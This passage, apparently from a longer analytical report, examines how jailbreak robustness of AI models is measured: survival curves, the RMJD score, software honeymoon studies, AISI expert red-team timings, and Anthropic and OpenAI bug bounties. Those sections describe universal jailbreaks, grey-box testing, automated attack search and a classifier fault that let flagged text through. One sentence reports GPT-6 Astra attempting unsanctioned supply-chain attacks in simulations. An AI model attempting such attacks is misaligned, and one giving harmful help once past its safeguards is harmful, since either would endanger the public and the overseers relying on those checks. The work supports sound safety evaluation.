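Phi-3 Mini is the weakest. A log-rank test, which compares the number of breaks at each step with the number expected if two models had the same curve, gives a p-value below 0.0001 for Phi-3 Mini against each of the others. The difference between Llama and Qwen isn't significant (p = 0.48), which is unsurprising because one had six broken requests and the other had four.

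Every unbroken request in this study got the full ten tries, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate after ten tries is the share of requests that never broke. An ordinary attack success rate gives the same information, but the Kaplan-Meier curve also shows when requests broke. For Phi-3 Mini, the values in the table imply an average hazard of about 11% per try over the first five tries and about 3% over the next five.

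Topol describes the early period as a window in which the model's "safety guardrails weaken" and suggests resetting the conversation as a defence. But Topol's procedure already started a fresh conversation for every try, so earlier tries could not have weakened the guardrails. More likely, the requests differed in difficulty. If half of the requests have a 50% chance of succeeding on each try and the other half have a 1% chance, the hazard on the first try is 25.5%. By the eleventh try, almost all the easy requests have already succeeded and the hazard is about 1%, although no request has become harder.

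*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how this mixing affects results over many attempts. For any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by the same factor with each attempt. The average over many problems can shrink much more slowly, following a power law, if enough of the problems have a success rate close to zero. Llama 3 8B, which lacked such a group of very hard cases, didn't show the power law under repeated jailbreak attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate of such attacks follows a clean power law at all. It also finds that a change in the curve's shape at very large numbers of attempts, reported in earlier work, could be a result of using small prompt sets. Extrapolating from ten attempts to a thousand therefore depends on the hardest requests, and a set of 60 contains very few of them.

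Successes can also come early when the attacker adapts to each refusal. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that successes were concentrated in the first steps of automated attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Topol's median times are also easy to misread, because they seem to cover only the requests that broke. A median calculated this way can make a robust model look as if it breaks quickly. The median survival time is the point at which half of all requests have broken. Topol reports a median of two tries for Llama, but 90% of the requests to Llama never broke. The reported median for Phi-3 Mini is also two, but its survival curve doesn't fall below a half until somewhere between the sixth and tenth tries.

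The judge is a more serious weakness. On 749 test cases that people had already labelled, its verdict matched the label 76.5% of the time, contradicted it 17.1% of the time and was inconclusive in the rest. Topol doesn't report how many of the contradictions were false alarms. Because the test stops at the first apparent jailbreak, the judge has up to ten chances to raise a false alarm on each request. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless replies, it would report jailbreaks on almost 10% of requests to a model that never gave a harmful answer. That is about the rate observed for Llama and more than the rate for Qwen, so their low rates could be partly or even mostly error. Phi-3 Mini's 52% is too high for small errors of this kind to explain, so it still looks weaker than the other two.

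### Putting a curve into one number

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a browser or a file system. The researchers built software that plays a malicious user in a conversation of several turns. They measured time in strategies, each a complete plan for getting the agent to carry out a harmful task. The software tried up to ten strategies on each task, with up to ten turns each, and stopped at the first success. If all ten strategies failed, the task counts as censored.

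To compare models, they turn the survival curve upside down. The discovery curve, Dis(s), is the share of tasks on which a jailbreak has been found by strategy s, or 1 − S(s). They then add up its values over the whole budget:

RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10).

RMJD stands for Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. "Restricted" means that it covers only the budget of ten strategies, because the effect of an eleventh is unknown. A task scores ten points if the first strategy succeeds, one point if the first success comes on the tenth, and zero if every strategy fails. RMJD is the average score over all tasks, so a higher value means earlier or more frequent jailbreaks.

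The measure distinguishes between models with the same attack success rate. Suppose two models are each jailbroken on 60% of tasks within ten strategies. If every successful jailbreak comes on the first strategy for one model and on the tenth for the other, their scores are 6 and 0.6.

But very different curves can produce the same score. A model that fails on the first strategy for half the tasks and never fails on the rest scores 5, and so does a model that fails on every task at the sixth strategy. An attacker with time for only one strategy would much prefer the first model, while a patient attacker would prefer the second. Evaluators therefore need to publish the curves along with the score, as Talokar and colleagues do. Scores from tests with different budgets also can't be compared.

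The choice of measure made little difference to their ranking of the models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next was the most willing to help, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the order was consistent at different budgets. The judging was also far better than in Topol's study. Human annotators checked 260 of the judge's decisions on whether a step had been completed, and they agreed with 99% of those it had marked as complete. However, the 176 prompts are four versions each of 44 tasks, so they contain less information than 176 unrelated prompts would, and confidence intervals that treat them as independent are probably too narrow.

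Talokar and colleagues also estimated how the hazard changes with the language of the attack, comparing each task with itself across languages. A hazard ratio below 1 means that jailbreaks come more slowly than in English. For Qwen3-Next in Telugu, the 95% interval was 0.44 to 0.74. Judging from the conversations, this seemed to be less a result of stronger safeguards than of the model often trying to help but using its tools too badly to complete the harmful task. A more capable successor might therefore be jailbroken faster in Telugu even if its safeguards were unchanged.

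### The honeymoon in software

Computer security researchers have also studied how soon people find flaws in a new product. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined 700 releases of 38 widely used programs, including operating systems and web browsers. In 431 releases (62%), the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw was longer than the time from that flaw to the second. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Engineers used to expect attackers to find flaws fastest just after a release, when the easy ones are still there. The paper calls the early period of safety the honeymoon, and its median length was 110 days.

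With constant hazards and no honeymoon effect, the first wait would be longer than the second in half of all releases, and the median ratio would be 1. If the first wait were 1.54 times as long on average, it would be longer in 61% of releases, very close to what Clark and colleagues found. An effect of this size shows up across 700 releases but could not be seen in any single one. Its exact size is uncertain because Clark and colleagues report median ratios of 1.23 for open-source programs and 1.48 for closed-source ones, and it is hard to see how the median for both together could be higher than either.

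Clark and colleagues explain that attackers need time to get to know a program, and that this familiarity matters more at first than the quality of the code. The best evidence comes from reused code. Of the first flaws found after a release, 77% also affected earlier versions, where they had gone unreported. The honeymoon ratio was also almost twice as high for flaws in new code as for flaws inherited from older versions. They suggest other mechanisms too, including that a first discovery attracts more attackers. In the notation above, familiarity raises r and publicity raises N, and the study can't separate the two effects.

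Some releases have no honeymoon because an old exploit works on them from the first day. Windows 7, for example, was vulnerable on its release day to viruses written for Windows XP. When Clark and colleagues included such cases, the median time to the first exploit fell from 110 to 83 days and the ratio fell to 1.0, which means the honeymoon disappeared.

This last finding applies best to language models. Attackers already have a stock of old attacks and long experience with a new model's predecessors, and they interact with it in ordinary language, so they have much less to learn than someone studying an unfamiliar program. Based on the software research, we would expect a short honeymoon or none, however good the safeguards are. The research also suggests that a model built in a really new way might go unbroken for a while simply because attackers don't know it yet.

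The length of the software honeymoon can't be compared directly with the time it takes to jailbreak an AI model. A software flaw entered the dataset only if someone had demonstrated a practical exploit, and most release-day jailbreaks would not meet a comparable standard, so the difference between 110 days and one or two days would mostly reflect different definitions of a break. The honeymoon ratio might still be useful, because it compares a product with itself and so cancels out much of the difference in popularity between products. Researchers could record the time to a second, independently found jailbreak of each model and check whether the first wait was unusually long, although the ratio would mean little until there were many models to compare.

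Clark and colleagues also describe a misleading comparison that resembles those between AI models. Microsoft credited its new security process with a 45% improvement because researchers found 66 vulnerabilities in Windows Vista during its first year, compared with 119 in Windows XP over the same period. But XP was about six years old by then and attackers knew it well, whereas only 28 vulnerabilities were found in its first year.

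In *Blood in the Water*, Clark, Blaze and Smith ask whether similar honeymoons exist outside software. Release-day jailbreak reports are not enough to settle this for language models because they rarely record anything after the first success.

### When nobody breaks it

The opposite mistake is to treat the absence of a break as proof of security. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, criticized offering a prize for cracking a product and then advertising that nobody had succeeded. One of his examples is FEAL, an encryption algorithm whose designers held such a contest in the 1980s. Nobody won, but cryptographers have since broken the algorithm repeatedly by other means.

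He objects that the rules are usually unfair because contestants often have to attack a system whose design is secret. This applies only partly to language models. Public red-teamers can't see how the classifiers work, but neither can most real attackers, and no contest rules limit what they may try. The objection applies more to a staged release like GPT-6 Astra's, where most potential attackers have to wait.

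Schneier also objects that the prizes are too small to attract serious work. At $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of an expert's time, with no guarantee of winning. Jailbreaking an easy target on release day can be worth the effort, because an hour's work can bring a large audience. But Schneier's argument still holds for difficult jailbreaks in domains such as biological weapons, which take much more work and which a responsible finder may be unable to publish.

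The objection that carries over most fully is that nobody controls the analysis. Schneier asks whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or whether they all tried the same things. Under the constant-hazard model, if 1,000 hours of independent work produce no break, the 95% lower bound on the average time to a break is about 330 hours. If all ten people repeated the same 100 hours of work, the bound is only 33 hours. Reports that nobody has jailbroken a model yet usually don't even include the total hours spent trying.

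Schneier's last example is an offer of $10,000 to the first person who steals a book from his house. If nobody claims the money, perhaps no competent burglar heard about the offer, or perhaps one got in, looked around and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to steal. Someone who finds a jailbreak that gives real help with a serious crime has the same reason to keep quiet, and the public record would then show the model as unbroken.

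## Timed tests by expert red teams

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can count the attackers in its own tests and the hours they spend, because its specialists attack one system at a time and record how long they work before they succeed. Nobody keeps these counts for attacks on a new model's release day. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the specialists' times across several systems.

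### What AISI times

AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, which AISI defines as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests for a given model. Most of its comparisons measure how long an expert takes to find a "strong" universal jailbreak, one that extracts forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it. A single harmful answer isn't enough, so NeuralTrust's one successful conversation with GPT-5 would not have counted.

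The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains why testers look for universal jailbreaks. Serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one faces a rapidly growing amount of work. If each exchange had an independent 90% chance of getting through, 50 in a row would succeed about 0.5% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle because the attacker can reuse it in every exchange.

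AISI also limits its main comparison to biological misuse, which it describes as one of the most heavily defended areas. Unlike public red-teamers, its testers can't give up on biology, switch to a topic such as petrol bombs, and report a quick success.

When a single team tests a fixed target, the number of attackers stays roughly steady, so a change in the time to a jailbreak is better evidence of a change in each attacker's hazard. Counting working hours also excludes delays that distort calendar time. But the hazard still depends on the team's skill and how much of the system it can see, as well as on the safeguards.

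### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and over seven hours on the later one. AISI doesn't name the models, but it puts the difference at about 40 times and says the finished attacks performed similarly.

Under the ratio test from the previous section, the jailbreak times of two equally robust models would differ by a factor of at least 40 with probability 2/41, or 4.9%. That only just meets the usual 5% standard, and it assumes a constant hazard. Experts' times probably vary less than a constant hazard implies, because a tester has to learn how the defences behave before getting past them. If a jailbreak takes two steps in sequence, each with the same constant hazard, the probability falls to about 0.35%.

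The result is weaker because AISI presents this pair as an example of progress in certain systems, not as a random draw from its tests. Suppose a team tests five equally robust systems once each, and its chance of finding a jailbreak in the next hour stays the same however long it has already spent. The chance that the longest time is at least 40 times the shortest is about 23%, and with ten systems it is about 49%. AISI had studied more than 30 systems by then, though probably not all of them in this way.

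The gap between the two times more likely comes from the kind of attack used on each system than from chance. AISI says its expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes by finding and applying an attack that was already public. The later system required a new attack, so the seven hours include the time spent inventing one.

Two models might each take seven hours to break with a new attack, but if one developer has left one public attack unblocked, an expert would break that model in 10 minutes. The other model would take 42 times as long, yet blocking that one attack could remove the whole difference. AISI's earlier system may have had one such gap, or it may have been weak in many ways. The recorded time doesn't show which, because timing stops at the first success.

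Blocking every public attack is still an improvement, and the example with 50 known attacks showed that it is hard to do. Public attacks are also the ones that people without special skills can use. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its expert to develop something like the attack on the later system. For novices working alone, the difference between the two systems could therefore be much greater than 40-fold. That difference would disappear if someone published the new attack and the developer failed to block it.

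The testers also changed over those six months. Davies says that every time defenders have made progress, his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks. This makes later models look less secure than they are. If the team had doubled its speed between the two tests, it would have needed about 14 hours to break the second model at its earlier speed, and the true improvement would be closer to 80 times than 40. For the same reason, defenses could be improving steadily even if each new model took seven hours to jailbreak.

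Automation could distort the series further. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A team with such a tool might spend far fewer expert hours on its next model, even if that model's safeguards were no weaker, because computers would do much of the work.

Developers fix the jailbreaks AISI reports, and their next model may include those fixes. If that model takes longer to jailbreak, the increase could partly reflect defenses against the methods this particular team prefers. A second team with different methods, testing the same model without seeing AISI's results, would show how much of the increase holds for other attackers.

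Davies told his audience that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take his team seven hours to break. He also said that the field was a long way from solving the problem when dedicated adversaries are trying hard. Both statements fit the evidence. The 40-fold figure is good evidence that one system was much harder to break than another, but it doesn't show how fast the industry is improving.

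### Differences between domains and providers

AISI's other comparisons hold more things constant. Davies reports that one model took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse alone, so the gap between providers doesn't come from mixing easy and hard subjects.

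| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio | Chance of such a ratio between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 | 4.9% |
| One model, other harms and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 | 6.5% |
| Two providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 | 18% |

The last column assumes constant hazards and doesn't account for how AISI chose the examples. On these numbers alone, none of the three comparisons is strong evidence.

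What we know about the safeguards matters more than the ratio for understanding the difference between domains. AISI explains that some components, such as additional monitoring models, cover only one category of malicious request. Attackers making other kinds of request face fewer layers of protection. AISI also says that it has often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, so the pattern isn't based on just one model. Categories with few harmless uses may also be easier to defend, because a developer can block more requests without frustrating legitimate customers. That would make biological weapons easier to guard against than cyberattacks, since attackers and defenders in cybersecurity ask many of the same questions.

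Protection can be uneven even within a category. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak. The measured time to jailbreak a model for "biological misuse" therefore depends on which requests the testers include.

The 10-minute figure also fits the release-day reports. If an expert can get a model to comply with most harmful requests in 10 minutes, a security firm with a prepared attack has ample time to get a Molotov cocktail recipe from a new model within a day.

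AISI's description of the attacks is also more convincing than the ratio for comparing providers. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which systems it gives the strongest defences.

Open-weight models are easier to break than the best-defended hosted models. The published summary of Davies's talk describes them as 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. According to AISI, experts break them about as quickly as they break poorly defended hosted models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without outer safeguards and cheaply remove its trained refusals, and the developer can't repair copies that other people run.

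AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so each of its published times is the time a successful jailbreak took.

### Does a smarter model resist better?

Davies recalls that when he entered the field, some people expected more capable models to understand harmful requests well enough to refuse them reliably. AISI tested this with data from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many models. It plotted each model's resistance to a selection of those attacks against its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

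The relation between GPQA scores and robustness was weak. A straight line based on GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The corresponding correlation is about 0.31, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Davies describes the trend as slightly positive, with more capable models tending to do a bit better.

A low R² doesn't prove that capability has no effect. In a sample of 20 models, for example, a correlation of 0.31 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.66, which includes both no relation and a fairly strong one. GPQA is also only one measure of capability, and Davies calls it flawed. The robustness data come from competition attacks rather than expert hours, so the result doesn't show how capability affects the time AISI needs.

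The plot is more useful as evidence against the expectation that each new generation will be safer because it is smarter. If capability were the main cause of robustness, the two should be much more closely related. AISI adds that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if its defences don't improve with it, since a weaker monitoring model may not follow everything the main model understands.

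OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that before GPT-5.4, the company replaced its older jailbreak benchmark with a harder one built on its own red-teaming. OpenAI runs this kind of test without the model's full set of outer safeguards. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, though Sol's rate of safe responses to severe biology requests was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.8%.

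OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Part of the new protection comes from classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can stop an answer midway. OpenAI built these layers separately, so they aren't a result of the model's greater ability. Blocking more activity doesn't necessarily make the safeguards more resistant to a determined attacker, and AISI tested that resistance directly.

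### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In 2026, AISI's published safeguard results shifted to cybersecurity. The Decoder reported that after six hours of expert work, AISI researchers had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. The attack worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. AISI could not verify the final configuration of the safeguards, so the six-hour figure may not apply to the version customers received.

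Six hours is close to the times for biological misuse in 2025, and much longer than the 10 minutes testers needed to jailbreak one model of that period for other harms. This may mean that strong protection had spread from biology to cybersecurity. By GPT-5.6, at least, OpenAI was using a common monitoring design for both domains. But the models and requests differed, and perhaps the testers' access did too, so the times don't form a single series.

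AISI and OpenAI then tested GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds. AISI reported jailbreaks, and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. According to OpenAI, the testers often developed them "within hours", and some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks also didn't seem to reduce the model's hacking ability on public benchmarks.

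AISI found attacks that kept working over many steps, which is more serious than getting a forbidden answer in a chat window. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it argues that an attacker who struggles at each step will probably fail. OpenAI gives no exact times, and "within hours" could mean two hours or 20, so readers can't tell whether Sol was harder to break than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI points out that AISI had information real attackers would lack. Its testers could read the policy's exact wording and the reasoning of the monitoring model that enforces it, and they immediately saw how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Security researchers call this grey-box access because the testers see part of the system's inner workings.

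This surely makes the testers faster, though OpenAI doesn't estimate by how much. Someone who knows which layer blocked an attempt can work on that layer, while an outsider has to guess. An outsider also risks losing the account, since OpenAI may restrict or ban users who repeatedly seek dangerous help. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need more hours than AISI did.

The objection is weaker against the finding that the jailbreaks exist. Inside information helps testers find an attack, but someone might not need special access to use a jailbreak that an insider leaked or an outsider found independently. OpenAI gives testers this much access so that they find weaknesses before attackers do, which makes sense only if outsiders could eventually find some of them too.

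OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expects further red-teaming to find similar ones. Customers can learn little about their present risk from an attack that no longer works on the released model, but finding new attacks in every round suggests that many remained. The time each round took would be more informative. If it rose from two hours to 20 as OpenAI made repairs, easy attacks would seem to be running out. If it stayed the same, the repairs would be blocking individual attacks without making the next one harder to find.

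OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. With the best attack from that search, the model solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under the initial safeguards and none after further repairs. With blocking switched off, it solved 83.0% using the same attack, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the drop to zero came from the repairs, not from a loss of ability.

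The zero applies only to that one attack. AISI's testers, who had privileged information, were finding other universal jailbreaks in hours. OpenAI doesn't give CyberGym scores for those, so their strength can't be compared directly with the automated attack's. But even if a large amount of computing is used without leaving a known working attack, that clearly doesn't set a minimum on the expert time a skilled, well-informed team would need to find one.

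Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the GPT-5.6 safeguards, starting on June 3, about five weeks before the system card appeared. OpenAI says it addressed all of their findings before launch. It calls the access it gave these testers "unprecedented". It also prefers teams it has used for earlier models, because they already know its systems and build up their techniques over time. Reusing teams is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes jailbreak times harder to compare between models. If testers gain experience and access with each release, they may break a better-defended model faster than its predecessor.

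### Models that AISI may not get to test

Some of AISI's tests don't measure how quickly safeguards can be broken. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, measured the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. For AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers turned off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt on its own during a simulated evaluation. There was no safeguard to defeat, so the attack rates can't be compared with the times for GPT-5.5 or the rounds on GPT-5.6 Sol.

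AISI also depends on developers for early access. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI could still attack a model after its public release, but its testers would be using ordinary accounts, without the feedback they had on GPT-5.6 Sol. If they took longer to jailbreak the model, that would partly be because they could see less of the system.

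Missing models could also bias the comparison. If developers are more likely to withhold models whose safeguards they doubt, the remaining times would make the industry look better defended than it is. The bias would be smaller or reversed if developers withhold models for other reasons, such as commercial secrecy or security at the testing site.

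## Counting effort in bounties and public trials

Schneier complained that nobody knew how much work went into a cracking contest. A company that pays outsiders to attack its own hosted model can estimate this, because every attempt passes through its servers. If nobody breaks the model, the company can report how many hours the attackers spent, and readers can judge how much their failure means.

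Anthropic estimated how many hours testers spent in a bounty for Constitutional Classifiers, which are input and output classifiers trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Anthropic has since developed better classifiers, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025), which reports the results, explains the estimate in unusual detail.

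### 113 reports, none universal

Anthropic invited 405 people to take part, nearly all from a pool of about 800 applicants. A language model graded the applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Sharma and colleagues count 183 people as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

The testers had two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. An answer counted if its score on a marking scheme was at least half the average for a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak had to produce answers that counted for all ten questions.

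None of the 113 reports did. Sharma and colleagues set aside 28, mostly as invalid or off topic, and found that nine of the rest answered more than six questions. When they required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports.

The software developer Simon Willison wrote that he was disappointed by the all-or-nothing goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. The nine near misses partly support him. But the researchers found that the highest-scoring reports got most of their points for harmless information related to the question, so the nine may overstate how much harmful information testers obtained. The goal also makes the result depend heavily on the hardest question, which only four reports answered, while more than 30 answered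 the easiest.

One other report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a fault in the software around the classifiers that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it, so they didn't count it. That is fair in a test of the classifiers, but a criminal using the same system would still have received the text. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore applies to the classifiers, not the whole system.

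The prototype was also too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked more than 95% of a large set of synthetic attacks, but the bounty's testers never attacked that version.

### Turning logs into hours

Anthropic's logs recorded when each tester sent a query, but not how long the tester spent thinking, reading or preparing the next attempt. Sharma and colleagues therefore divided time into buckets of a fixed length, d, and counted a tester as active in any bucket that contained at least one of that person's queries. The estimated total is

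hours = d × number of active buckets.

The estimate depends heavily on the bucket length d. Suppose a tester sends queries at 10:05, 10:20, 10:50 and 14:10. With half-hour buckets, three are active and the estimate is 1.5 hours. With one-hour buckets, the estimate is two hours, and with two-hour buckets starting at 10:00, it is four. If the tester says the work took two hours, one-hour buckets fit best.

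The researchers chose the bucket length, d, in this way, but for a whole group at once. They surveyed testers during the programme, paid $50 for each reply and told them the payment didn't depend on the hours they reported. From 69 replies, they found the d that brought the group's estimated total hours closest to its reported total, then applied it to everyone.

A different 69 people would have given a somewhat different d. To estimate how much the results would vary, the researchers used a bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. They drew 69 replies at random with replacement from the original 69, so some appeared several times and others not at all, then recalculated d and the total. They repeated this 100,000 times and looked at the spread of the results.

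They also checked whether that spread was wide enough. In 1,000 random splits, they used 45 of the replies to predict the total hours reported in the other 24. The predicted range contained the reported total 90% of the time only when it ran from about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the bootstrap results, which should have contained it 99.9% of the time. The plain bootstrap therefore gave far too narrow a range. With this correction, the estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000" hours in the paper's abstract is close to the bottom of that interval.

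The interval doesn't account for testers who exaggerate their hours, a risk Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Their check compares predicted reports with actual reports, so it would work just as well if everyone overstated their hours by 20%, but the true total would then be about 3,900 hours. The 69 people who answered may also have worked differently from those who didn't.

Automated traffic can also inflate the estimate, since a script that sends a query every few minutes overnight would fill every time bucket without anyone working. The researchers removed queries that arrived at more than 1.5 times the fastest manual rate, and the estimate changed by less than 150 hours, or about 3%. This rules out a large contribution from fast scripts but not from slow ones.

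Schneier's objection about repeated work also applies. Under the constant-hazard model, if testers spend 4,720 independent hours without finding a universal jailbreak, we can be 95% confident that the average time to find one is above roughly 1,600 hours. If five people on average pursued each idea separately, that lower bound falls to about 315 hours.

### Five days and 3,700 hours

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the new method. The demonstration had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader marked the answers. According to Anthropic's own account on its website, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another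 borderline, and decided the other two didn't meet the contest's criteria.

The amount of work behind this result depends on whom we count.

| Who counts | People | Chats | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who passed at least one level | 339 | More than 300,000 | About 3,700 |
| All users | 13,960 | More than 800,000 | More than 10,000 |

Anthropic leads with the smaller group to measure the system against people with jailbreaking experience. The larger group would make the safeguards look more robust. But the smaller group is selected by results, so it leaves out anyone who worked hard and never passed the first level.

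The system lasted less than a week, but 3,700 hours is almost two years of full-time work for one person, and that work produced a single universal jailbreak. The 339 users put in about 530 hours a day, compared with roughly 80 a day in the earlier bounty. At the bounty's pace, the work of those first five days would have taken about a month.

Neither figure is the time the winners needed. Anthropic doesn't report their individual hours, which could have been 20 or 100, so the result can't be compared with AISI's expert times.

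The demonstration also doesn't show that the public faced a weaker system than the bounty's testers. Participants in the two tests spent about 8,400 hours in total and found one universal jailbreak. If both systems were equally hard to break, there would have been a 44% chance of that jailbreak turning up in the demonstration.

### The successor classifiers

Anthropic continued to run bounties as it redesigned the classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They count "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They divide this count by the number of queries because some versions were tested much more than others.

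| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier, which reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The last-generation version used the same basic design as the prototype that had survived the first bounty, yet testers found four universal jailbreaks in it, after 27 hours each on average. They probably found them in the programme described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 27 hours cover only the successful testers' own work, so they can't be compared with the 4,720 hours that all testers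 spent on the prototype. Still, testers found no universal jailbreaks in the prototype, which suggests that it succeeded partly because it refused so many requests. Anthropic had tuned the later version to refuse about 0.1% of a public collection of chats.

The production version did best. In an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found no universal jailbreak and only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the production version and the last-generation one were equally vulnerable per query, chance alone would produce a split of their combined 14 vulnerabilities at least this favourable to the production version about 15% of the time.

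Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the production version had the longest minimum time to a vulnerability. This is weak evidence, because that minimum comes from one discovery, while the last-generation version's comes from 13. They warn that such measures depend on how much testing each version received, so they prefer the rate per query.

The hours also need careful interpretation. For the production version, the researchers counted time in five-minute buckets and reported no uncertainty interval. Dividing the attempts by the hours gives about 114 an hour, or one every 32 seconds. That is fast for someone who reads the answers, so software probably sent a good share of the attempts.

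Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. This result appears only in a footnote. Bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar contests on biological misuse but published much less about them. Its *Bio bug bounty* offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept those prizes and also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. OpenAI chose the participants by invitation and application, and a non-disclosure agreement covered all their findings.

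In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions from ten to five and limited testing to the model in the Codex desktop application. Fewer questions make a universal jailbreak easier. A method with an independent 80% chance of success on each question would succeed on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. A win against GPT-5.5 would therefore not be directly comparable to a win against GPT-5, even though the prize is the same $25,000.

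OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), from July, made the contest a permanent private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The announcement doesn't report the results of the earlier rounds. Perhaps nobody won the $25,000 prize and OpenAI wanted to attract stronger attackers, or perhaps somebody did and OpenAI wanted more reports. These announcements also omit the numbers of participants, queries and hours, so even a statement that nobody had won would be hard to interpret.

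### What a prize changes

Bounties attract people who would not spend weeks on a hard biology problem just to share a screenshot of a jailbreak, but they don't pay most of them well. Anthropic's first bounty paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour, a sixth of the rate Schneier assumed for an expert in 1998. Many participants were probably working for the interest, the reputation or a small chance of a large payment. Specialists who can earn more elsewhere may have stayed away.

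The public demonstration began without a prize. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The first complete pass came about three days later, and Anthropic eventually paid $55,000 to the four people who passed. The prizes may have kept people working on the last levels, but they might have finished anyway.

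Payment rules also influence what testers look for. For the two-stage and production versions, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Someone with a jailbreak that worked on six of eight questions then had less reason to report it and more reason to keep improving it. This change may explain part of the fall in reported vulnerabilities, although testers also received sample questions and marking schemes that made their work easier.

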